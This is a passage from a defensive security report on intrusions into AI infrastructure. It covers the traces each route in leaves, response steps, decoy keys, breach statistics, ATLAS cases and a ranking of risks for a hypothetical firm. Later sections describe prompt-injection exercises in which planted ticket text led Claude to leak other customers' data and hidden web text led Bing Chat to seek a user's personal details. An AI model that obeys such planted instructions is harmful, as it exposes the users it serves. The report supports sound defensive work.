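
Gund and Maniath are less consistent here about how the intruder got in. They first say only that the intruder likely exploited the exposed Kestra server, and mention CVE-2026-49869, a flaw that lets attackers bypass its login, as context. Later they say with high confidence that the intruder likely exploited that flaw. The records they describe better support the first statement, because someone with a stolen Kestra login could have created the same workflows. Kestra's own records of logins and new workflows might have shown whether the intruder bypassed the login or used a stolen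 one.

### What each way in leaves behind

| Way in | Trace | Where to look | What default logs usually contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open inference server | Unexplained model use or unfamiliar models | Proxy log, list of models | Almost nothing about prompts on Ollama |
| Stolen API key | Unexplained model use or bills | Provider's usage records | Totals, but often not the prompts |
| Flaw in a gateway or workflow tool | The server starts a shell or contacts a strange address | Process and network records | Some web requests, but few program starts |
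| Stolen workload identity | The role uses a cloud service for the first time | Cloud audit log | Later cloud activity, but not the theft |
| Malicious package | A new version shortly before the first alert | Installer and build logs | The version, if the firm keeps the logs |
| Malicious model file | Outbound traffic or a new program when the model loads | Process and network records | Almost nothing |
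| Poisoned training data | An unusual batch before the model's answers change | Provenance records | Almost nothing |
| Prompt injection | A tool call that no user asked for | The agent's log of its inputs and tool calls | Perhaps the tool call, but not the text behind it |

Intrusions that begin with a model file, poisoned data or a prompt sent to an open server are the hardest to trace from default logs. Prompt injection can be almost as hard to trace, because a tool call looks legitimate unless the log also includes the text the agent had read. On Wiz's decoys, attackers kept their commands out of the application's logs by having the machine fetch them from Pastebin, a text-sharing site.

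The firm should record program starts and outbound connections on its gateway and GPU hosts, and link each of the agent's tool calls to the messages and documents the agent had read. These logs take up storage, contain customers' messages, and can also contain keys. LiteLLM reported in March 2026 that a fault in its logging could copy users' keys into spending records and traces.

Wiz recommends an alert whenever an AI server starts a shell, because this catches many attacks however the attacker got in. It would not catch a thief who uses a stolen key on another computer, and it could miss the RAGFlow hook, which ran inside the application once installed. On Kestra, the alert would go off during normal work, so it would be better to watch for new workflows and use of the Docker socket. A familiar folder name is also a poor sign that files are safe, since one attacker hid a miner on Wiz's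 Langflow decoy in a folder with the same name as the settings folder of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Costs can rise without any intrusion. In July 2026, a LiteLLM fault stopped some customers from reusing text that a model had already processed, and their daily spending doubled or tripled. Their requests still succeeded, and the amount of work had not changed. A firm with a sudden large bill should therefore check whether the number of requests also rose and, if so, which keys and addresses they came from.

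### Working back to the way in

The first alert may come long after an intruder gets in. LiteLLM's October compromise began at least ten days before the malicious release appeared. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), build jobs copied secrets on 10 October, and the intruder deleted the records of those jobs within minutes, then deleted more records after publishing the release. A firm should send its logs to a separate system as events happen, using an account that can add records but not delete them.

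An outside researcher reported the malicious release 27 minutes after it appeared. Wang says LiteLLM learned of the release shortly before 13:00 UTC, almost an hour after that report. The intruder had begun overriding the project's release restrictions at 10:08 UTC, an hour and a half before publication, so an earlier warning was possible. However, an alert then would have had to wake someone to be useful, because it was 3:08 a.m. in California.

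The first explanation can also be wrong. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for PyTorch users, records LiteLLM's early theory that the intruder had found a developer's GitHub token in the logs of an exposed internal gateway. LiteLLM later traced the token to its agent system. Early on, the company had assumed that the intruder had every credential it owned. If it had acted only on its first theory, it could have failed to disable the master key published in May.

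A package updated shortly before the first alert may have let the attacker in, but the timing may also be a coincidence. If the firm updates packages on its gateway two days a week, about 29% of unrelated alerts would come within 24 hours after an update. The investigator should compare the package with its source or with a list of known malicious versions before concluding that it caused the intrusion.

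Sometimes the firm's own systems contain no trace because the thief took the key from someone else. *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys* (Heaton, 2026) counts six suppliers, including companies that host applications and databases, that disclosed between 14 and 21 October that secrets had leaked. If someone misuses a key and the firm finds no sign of an intrusion, it should ask every supplier that held a copy whether the key could have leaked from there. The firm may still never find the source, in which case it should keep open every explanation it hasn't ruled out.

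### Why removing the miner or package is not enough

A cryptocurrency miner is often the easiest part of an intrusion to notice, because it slows the machine down. In Microsoft's LiteLLM case, deleting the miner would have left behind the new SSH key, scheduled jobs, and programs that restarted themselves. It also would not have revoked the stolen keys or closed the original way in. The intruder had marked some files as unchangeable, so an ordinary attempt to delete them would have failed.

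There may also have been more than one intruder. The attacker in that case searched for other people's miners and removed their scheduled jobs. The attacker may run those commands on every machine they enter, so this doesn't prove that anyone else had been there. But the firm shouldn't assume that one miner accounts for everything it finds.

Installing a clean version of a package over a compromised one may leave the malicious files behind. For LiteLLM's October release, the Korean post therefore advises owners to delete those files before installing the clean version.

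### The order of response

The firm should decide on the order before an intrusion, because a hurried response can destroy the evidence or give the intruder new keys.

1. Save the records. Copy the logs to another system, take a snapshot of the disk and, if possible, the memory, and list the running programs and package versions. Do this before restarting anything, because a miner may exist only in memory, and deleting a container usually deletes the changes made inside it.
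2. Isolate the machine by blocking its network connections, without switching it off. If the intruder could control Docker, isolate the whole host and every container on it.
3. Revoke every credential that the affected process could read, even if nobody has misused it yet. Create the replacements on a clean computer, and don't enter them on the old server.
4. Rebuild the server from a trusted image and close the way in. If the way in is unknown, close every plausible one before reconnecting the server.
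5. Look for use of the stolen credentials in cloud accounts, model services, code repositories and databases. Start from the earliest date the intruder could have had access, which may be well before the first alert.

Saving the records first costs money if a thief is already using a key. Half an hour of copying would cost $50 in the earlier example, where the thief spent $100 an hour, and nearly $600 at the rate of METR's thief. If the intruder is copying customers' data, the firm should block the network at once and take the snapshots afterwards. After LiteLLM was compromised in March, Trend Micro advised deleting the package and replacing credentials immediately. That limits the damage quickly, but could leave the firm unable to establish when the malware ran or what it could read.

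There are usually more credentials to revoke than people expect. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that the October malware collected SSH keys, cloud and Kubernetes credentials, browser passwords, tokens for AI coding tools and the provider keys in the gateway's database. On cloud machines it also requested the temporary credentials of the machine's role, so the firm should cancel the role's current sessions if the cloud provider allows it.

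Failing to replace one credential after a breach can let an intruder back in. Heaton describes an October breach at Zeabur, a company that hosts applications, in which the attacker read roughly 3.2 million environment variable records from 321,810 accounts. Zeabur had replaced credentials after an earlier breach in August but missed its administrator tokens, which never expired and had not changed since January 2024. Listing in advance which credentials each server can read makes such a mistake less likely.

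The new keys shouldn't be entered until a clean server is ready because, in a case like RAGFlow's, the hook would capture any replacements typed into the old one. The appliance firm's support agent therefore can't answer difficult questions until the rebuild is finished. A tested template for the gateway would shorten the outage.

Tracing where stolen secrets have been used is urgent. Assured Intelligence (2026) reports that after LiteLLM's March compromise, Wiz saw attackers check stolen secrets and then use them to explore Amazon accounts and misuse GitHub build jobs. The exploration sometimes began within 24 hours of the theft. A search limited to the infected machine would have missed this activity.

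### Decoy keys as alarms

A decoy key looks like a real credential but gives access to nothing of value, and any attempt to use it raises an alarm. The firm might put one in the gateway's environment variables, another in its database and a third among its build system's secrets. Each should be different, so that the alarm shows where the thief found the key. No program should use them, which keeps false alarms rare, though a security scanner or a curious employee could still set one off.

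In Microsoft's LiteLLM case, the intruder collected any environment variable with a suitable name, so they would probably have collected a decoy there too. A decoy might also have given LiteLLM more warning in October. Wang writes that the intruder mainly looked for keys to model providers. If they had found a decoy in the build system on 10 October and tried it that day, the company would have had more than ten days to respond before the malicious release.

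A decoy key raises an alarm only if the thief tries it and the attempt is recorded. Amazon's audit log can record attempts to use an Amazon key, but a model provider may not tell a customer about a failed request. An experienced thief may recognise a decoy from a popular service and leave it alone. Someone who sends prompts through an open server doesn't need a key. The RAGFlow hook would have missed any decoy that the owner had entered before the hook was installed. The alarm also shows only where the thief found the key, so the firm still has to work out how they got there.

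### Testing the alarms

The firm can test its detection by producing a harmless version of each trace on a test system. For example, a tester could load a model file that contacts an address the firm owns, script an agent to call a tool without a user's request, or make the gateway start a shell that prints the date. The tester should also try a decoy key from an outside network. In each case, the firm should measure how long the right person takes to see the alert, including at night.

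These tests can reveal gaps in ready-made searches. One of the searches Gund and Maniath published looks for LiteLLM, RAGFlow or Kestra starting a shell or similar program, but reports it only if the command contains one of six terms associated with these attacks. It would miss the shell that prints the date, and might miss an attacker who worded a command differently. A broader search would catch both but produce more false alarms to review.

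A successful test covers only the action tried, on that system and software version. Alarms can also stop working without anyone noticing. FutureSearch, which discovered the malware in LiteLLM in March, later updated the gateway and lost cost data that its billing program relied on. The program recorded that it had found no data and finished without an error. A firm should therefore repeat the tests after each major update and set an alert for when expected records stop arriving.

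## How these intrusions compare with ordinary ones, and what to close first

A firm cannot close every way in at once, so it has to choose an order. Records of past intrusions help, but the largest collections cover all kinds of systems, and the few about AI measure quite different things.

### How ordinary intrusions begin

Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, investigates intrusions for its clients. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of this work in 2025. Attackers most often got in by exploiting software flaws, for the sixth year running.

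In Verizon's 2026 breach report, exploited flaws overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the report's 19 years, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The report covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, and Security Point Break (2026) puts the sample at more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* says Verizon combines its own records with data from incident responders, police and industry.

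IBM publishes a third study, for which the Ponemon Institute collected data from 602 breached organisations. eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* says phishing ranked first in this sample.

| Study | Exploited flaws | Stolen credentials | Phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | 32% | 9% | 11% by voice, 6% by email |
| Verizon | 31%, up from 20% | 13% | Not compared here |
| IBM | Not the most common | Not the most common | Most common |

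Mandiant's shares, which SecurityWeek lists, leave out cases where investigators could not identify the way in, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Another 10% of Mandiant's cases began with a prior compromise, in which one intruder used access another had gained. The first intruder typically took more than eight hours to hand over access in 2022, but the median was 22 seconds in 2025, probably because many first intruders now install the second group's malware automatically. A firm that finds a minor infection therefore can't assume it has hours before a more dangerous intruder arrives.

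Mandiant and Verizon report very similar figures for exploited flaws, though some incidents could be in both samples. Verizon's figure for stolen credentials is harder to compare with earlier years. It fell to 13% partly because Verizon now counts pretexting (deceiving someone with an invented story) separately.

### Breaches of AI systems

IBM (2026) reports that more than 20% of the 602 organisations in its sample had a breach that targeted AI models or applications, up from 13% in the previous year's report (IBM, 2025). Every organisation in the 2026 sample had suffered some kind of breach, so the 20% figure doesn't apply to companies in general. Some of the increase may have occurred because more companies now have AI systems to attack.

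The most common causes were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins (27%) and cloud misconfigurations (27%). If these are shares of the organisations with an AI breach, each is only about 33 organisations, so small differences between causes mean little. *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls* (Joos, 2026) gives "about one in five" for such entry points, but IBM's own figure is the better one.

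The 92% in that title means that nearly all organisations with an AI breach had weak access controls. Organisations without one may have had equally weak controls, so IBM would need to compare the two groups to find out how much the controls matter.

IBM reported that one in four malicious breaches was "AI-enabled", meaning that the attackers used AI, mostly for deepfake impersonation and malware. This figure covers attacks on any kind of system, so it doesn't measure how often AI systems are breached.

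### What the ATLAS cases add

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue is the only one of these sources that describes attacks on AI systems step by step. Its July 2026 data file has 68 case studies, and 50 of them include an initial access step.

| Technique under initial access | Real attacks | Researchers' exercises | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromising the AI supply chain | 7 | 11 | 18 |
| Planting text where a model will read it | 0 | 13 | 13 |
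| Using valid accounts | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Exploiting a public-facing application | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Deceiving a model that controls access | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Drive-by compromise | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Phishing | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The rows add up to 53 because three of the 50 cases use two techniques each. Fourteen cases are real attacks and 36 are exercises. This split is approximate because, for most cases before number 41, it is based on the descriptions of the steps rather than MITRE's own label.

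Counting seven real supply chain cases overstates the evidence. Only two, the false PyTorch component and the postmark-mcp email tool, describe code that stole data from people who installed it. In another, users taught the chatbot Tay to be offensive, but nobody gained access to a system. In the case about open Ray clusters, MITRE writes that attackers could have replaced a company's models but doesn't record that anyone did.

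In one of the two real cases under valid accounts, AI was the attackers' tool, not their target. The Russian group APT28 used a hijacked government email account to send malware to Ukraine's security and defence sector, and the malware used a language model to write its commands.

The count of zero recorded attacks using planted text is out of date. The July file omits the attempt on Cline's bot in January 2026 and the LiteLLM compromise that March. Still, a record of 13 exercises and no attacks suggests that researchers have studied prompt injection far more than attackers have used it.

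### Why these figures cannot be merged

Exploited applications appear in 10% of the ATLAS cases with an initial access step and in 32% of Mandiant's intrusions. MITRE publishes cases that teach defenders something new, so it would leave out another cryptocurrency miner on an open server. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show that attackers exploit AI systems less often than other systems.

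Each of the other sources is selective in a different way. Mandiant sees organisations that have noticed an intrusion and can afford investigators. IBM's results depend on what breached organisations know about the breach, and staff may be more likely to remember a suspicious email than to find an exploited flaw in a log. Honeypots record only attacks on services that anyone can reach, so open servers could rank first in honeypot data even if most losses came from stolen passwords.

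The sources also count different things. A decoy counts every request, and one attacker can send thousands, while Verizon counts a breach once, however many requests it took. Adding the counts together or averaging the percentages would therefore be meaningless. Each source still separately supports the conclusion that exploited flaws, stolen credentials and suppliers matter, so a firm can rely on it.

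### What is different about AI systems

These intrusions differ from ordinary ones mostly in degree. A gateway that holds several providers' keys is like a password store or a build server, which attackers have long valued for the credentials it holds. Model files that run code are like office documents with macros, small programs that run when someone opens the document. Tools that ship without a login have the same weakness as early versions of Redis and MongoDB.

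Computing power was worth stealing before language models existed, but GPU hosts are worth more because an intruder can resell access to the model as well as mine cryptocurrency. Even a server with no confidential data is therefore a target, which many owners of test machines don't expect.

Content that acts as instructions is the exception because, unlike the older problems, it has no complete fix. One ATLAS exercise, which closely resembles the appliance firm's situation, involved only valid accounts and no software that needed a patch. Researchers used a company's public help portal to file a support ticket containing hidden instructions. A support engineer then asked Claude, which was connected to the ticket system, to help with the ticket. Claude collected the details of other customers' tickets and posted them in a reply that the researchers could read.

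Another ATLAS case combines an old problem, missing or bypassed logins, with the newer risk of exposing an AI agent. A researcher found hundreds of control pages for ClawdBot, a personal agent now called OpenClaw, on the public internet. Some had no login, and a badly configured proxy let the researcher past the login on others. The pages revealed keys for Anthropic, Slack and other services, and in at least one case the agent ran commands with full control of its container. A working login would have kept the researcher out, but without one, a mistake on a single page exposed both the agent and the services it connected to.

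### Whether most of this is ordinary neglect

Many investigators think AI has barely changed the causes of intrusions. Google's full *M-Trends 2026* report (2026) says the "vast majority" of successful intrusions still come from human and systemic failures, and Google does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers blame the rise in exploited flaws more on slow patching than on attackers' use of AI, though they expect new models to make the problem worse. IBM lists compromised connections and misconfigured clouds, both familiar problems, as the two leading causes of AI breaches.

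The best reply is that ordinary good practice is too slow for these products, or doesn't cover them. According to OffSeq's *Verizon DBIR 2026*, organisations took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully and patched only 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be using. Attackers tried several of the 2026 flaws in AI software within a day, so a firm that patched twice as fast as the median could still be weeks late. Many scanners skipped the disputed flaw in Ray, so they didn't flag it to cluster owners as something to patch.

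The investigators' samples also end too early to settle whether attackers are getting into AI systems in new ways. Mandiant's covers 2025, Verizon's ends in October 2025 and IBM's ends in February 2026, all before the LiteLLM compromises and most of the gateway attacks described here. The general figures cover all systems, so a new pattern of intrusions into AI systems would hardly change them.

The neglect view is more useful for deciding what to do first. Closing ports, adding logins and replacing leaked keys would have stopped most of the documented real attacks on AI systems. The view becomes a poor guide once a firm has done this work, because the remaining ways in are mostly through suppliers and text from strangers, neither of which can be patched.

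### Phishing and insiders

An attacker who can persuade an employee to hand over a login doesn't need a software flaw. Email phishing has declined, but voice phishing, in which the attacker telephones the employee, has become the second most common way in among intrusions reported by Mandiant. According to Google Cloud, it was the most common way into cloud services, accounting for 23% of intrusions. Many AI systems run in rented cloud accounts, where one administrator's login may control the GPU hosts, the storage and the model services.

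Passkeys help because an employee can't read one out over the telephone. An attacker may instead call the help desk, pretend to be an employee who has lost a phone, and ask for a new login. The help desk should call back on a number the firm already has, and require a manager's confirmation before giving an administrator a new login. These checks will make employees who really have lost a phone wait longer to get back to work.

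AI services give attackers new places to use old deceptions. In one ATLAS exercise, a researcher registered an organisation on Hugging Face under a real company's name. The company's employees found it without being sent an email, assumed it was official, joined and uploaded private models, which the researcher could then read and change. A company should register its own name on the hubs its staff use and tell them which account is genuine.

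An attacker can even use a model to persuade people. In another exercise, hidden text on a web page made Microsoft's Bing Chat try to get its user to give personal details and click a link that would send those details to the attacker.

Insiders are rarer but harder to notice. Mandiant's cases include North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs under false identities. Such a hire counts as an intrusion because the firm meant to give the access to somebody else. These intrusions took a median of 122 days to discover, compared with 14 days for all intrusions. Video identity checks are less reliable than they were because deepfakes can imitate a face. Meeting new staff in person is more reliable, though a fully remote firm may find it expensive.

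Honest employees can also create a way in by using AI tools without authorisation. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that incidents involving such use more than doubled in a year in IBM's study. Employees mostly turn to these tools because their employer offers no AI tools or takes months to approve one.

### Suppliers and the Cathedral case

A supplier may have a login to the firm's systems, or run software that holds the firm's data. Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) reports that a third party was involved in 30% of breaches, twice the previous year's share. OffSeq says third-party breaches rose by another 60% in the 2026 edition, which would make the share about 48% if both figures measure the same thing. These breaches overlap with the other categories, because an attacker may reach a supplier through a flaw or a stolen password.

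In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup, said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (eSecurity Planet, October 2026). Cathedral said it had reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations with its models. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug bounty programme, which pays researchers for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

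Both accounts of the data may be accurate. Losing salary records and messages is serious for the people concerned, and Anthropic's list of what stayed safe covers what an AI company's competitors would most want. The dispute over the rules matters for judging Cathedral's conduct, but not for assessing whether a criminal could have done the same thing.

The case also shows why a company should judge its defences by more than whether they protect its models. If Anthropic is right, the separation between its business software and its models worked. But the business software was still worth entering for an attacker, and its security depended partly on another company's code.

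The appliance firm should list every outside company and connected application that can log in to its systems. Many connections use OAuth tokens that last for months, and attackers now collect these tokens, according to Google Cloud. The firm can delete connections that nobody uses, limit the rest to the data they need, and give the labelling contractor an account that works only from the contractor's network. These changes will sometimes break a connection that someone still relies on, so the firm should tell staff before removing anything.

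### Attackers who use AI agents

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) says these attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to models. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not a new kind of attack, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

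This supports the neglect view, with one qualification. An agent's persistence matters because human attackers choose targets partly by how long an attack takes. If an agent can work on a small retailer all weekend for a few pounds, it may become worthwhile to attack firms that never justified a skilled attacker's time. The resold access also connects these attacks to LLMjacking, since the model use in an attack on one firm can be billed to another firm whose key was stolen.

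Other sources record the same trend without measuring it well. TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* says researchers documented the first state-sponsored attack carried out by AI during the period Verizon's report covers. According to MITRE, the October version of ATT&CK added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. In IBM's data, the share of breaches that were AI-enabled rose by 56% in a year, from about 16% to 25%. These breaches cost $6 million on average, about $1 million more than breaches in general. But many of the attacks hit financial companies, where breaches are expensive anyway, so AI may not be the reason for the extra cost.

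### Ranking the appliance firm's ways in

No source measures how often attackers try each way into a firm like this one, so any ranking involves judgement. Suppose that the firm's gateway, inference servers and GPU hosts all accept connections from the internet. The table grades each way in from 1 to 3 on three questions:

- Reach: can anyone try it directly (3), does the attacker first need someone else's mistake or cooperation (2), or a foothold inside the firm (1)?
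- Seen: do attackers try it routinely (3), have there been repeated real cases (2), or is most of the evidence from research (1)?
- Exposes: does it give access to many systems (3), to one machine, tool or set of records (2), or only to a model and its computing time (1)?

Ways in with the same total are ranked by what they expose. The last column gives the order for a firm with no public server.

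| Way in | Reach | Seen | Exposes | Total | Place | Place with no public server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model gateway | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| API keys and staff logins | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| GPU hosts | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Packages and agent tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Suppliers' access | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Inference servers | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| Support chat and mailbox | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
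| Document store | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | Joint 8 | Joint 6 |
| Model files and container images | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | Joint 8 | Joint 6 |
| Fine-tuning data | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 9 |

The exact places in the middle of the table are unreliable, because changing one grade can move a row several places. But if any single grade is off by one, the first-placed row still stays in the top three in either ordering.

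The firm should also consider how long each repair takes. An open inference server ranks only sixth, but an administrator can close it in minutes, so there is no reason to wait. Moving the gateway and the GPU hosts to a private network may take a day or two, including tests. Together these changes deal with three of the first six rows.

Redesigning the support agent takes longer, perhaps several weeks, so the firm should start early even though the agent ranks seventh. That rank depends heavily on the agent's permissions. If the agent could search every customer's orders, it would expose as much as a bad package on the gateway and would tie with packages for fourth place.

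### If the firm has no public server

Taking the three kinds of server off the internet lowers their grades for both reach and observed attacks, because nearly all recorded attacks came from outside. The servers stay on the list because customers' image links, malicious web pages and bad packages can still reach them. The gateway stays fifth because it still holds both providers' keys.

Keys and staff logins then come first, starting with spending caps and administrators' accounts. Packages come second, and suppliers' accounts and connected applications third.

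The support agent is no more dangerous than before, but it moves up to fourth because it is now the only part of the system that a stranger can reach directly.
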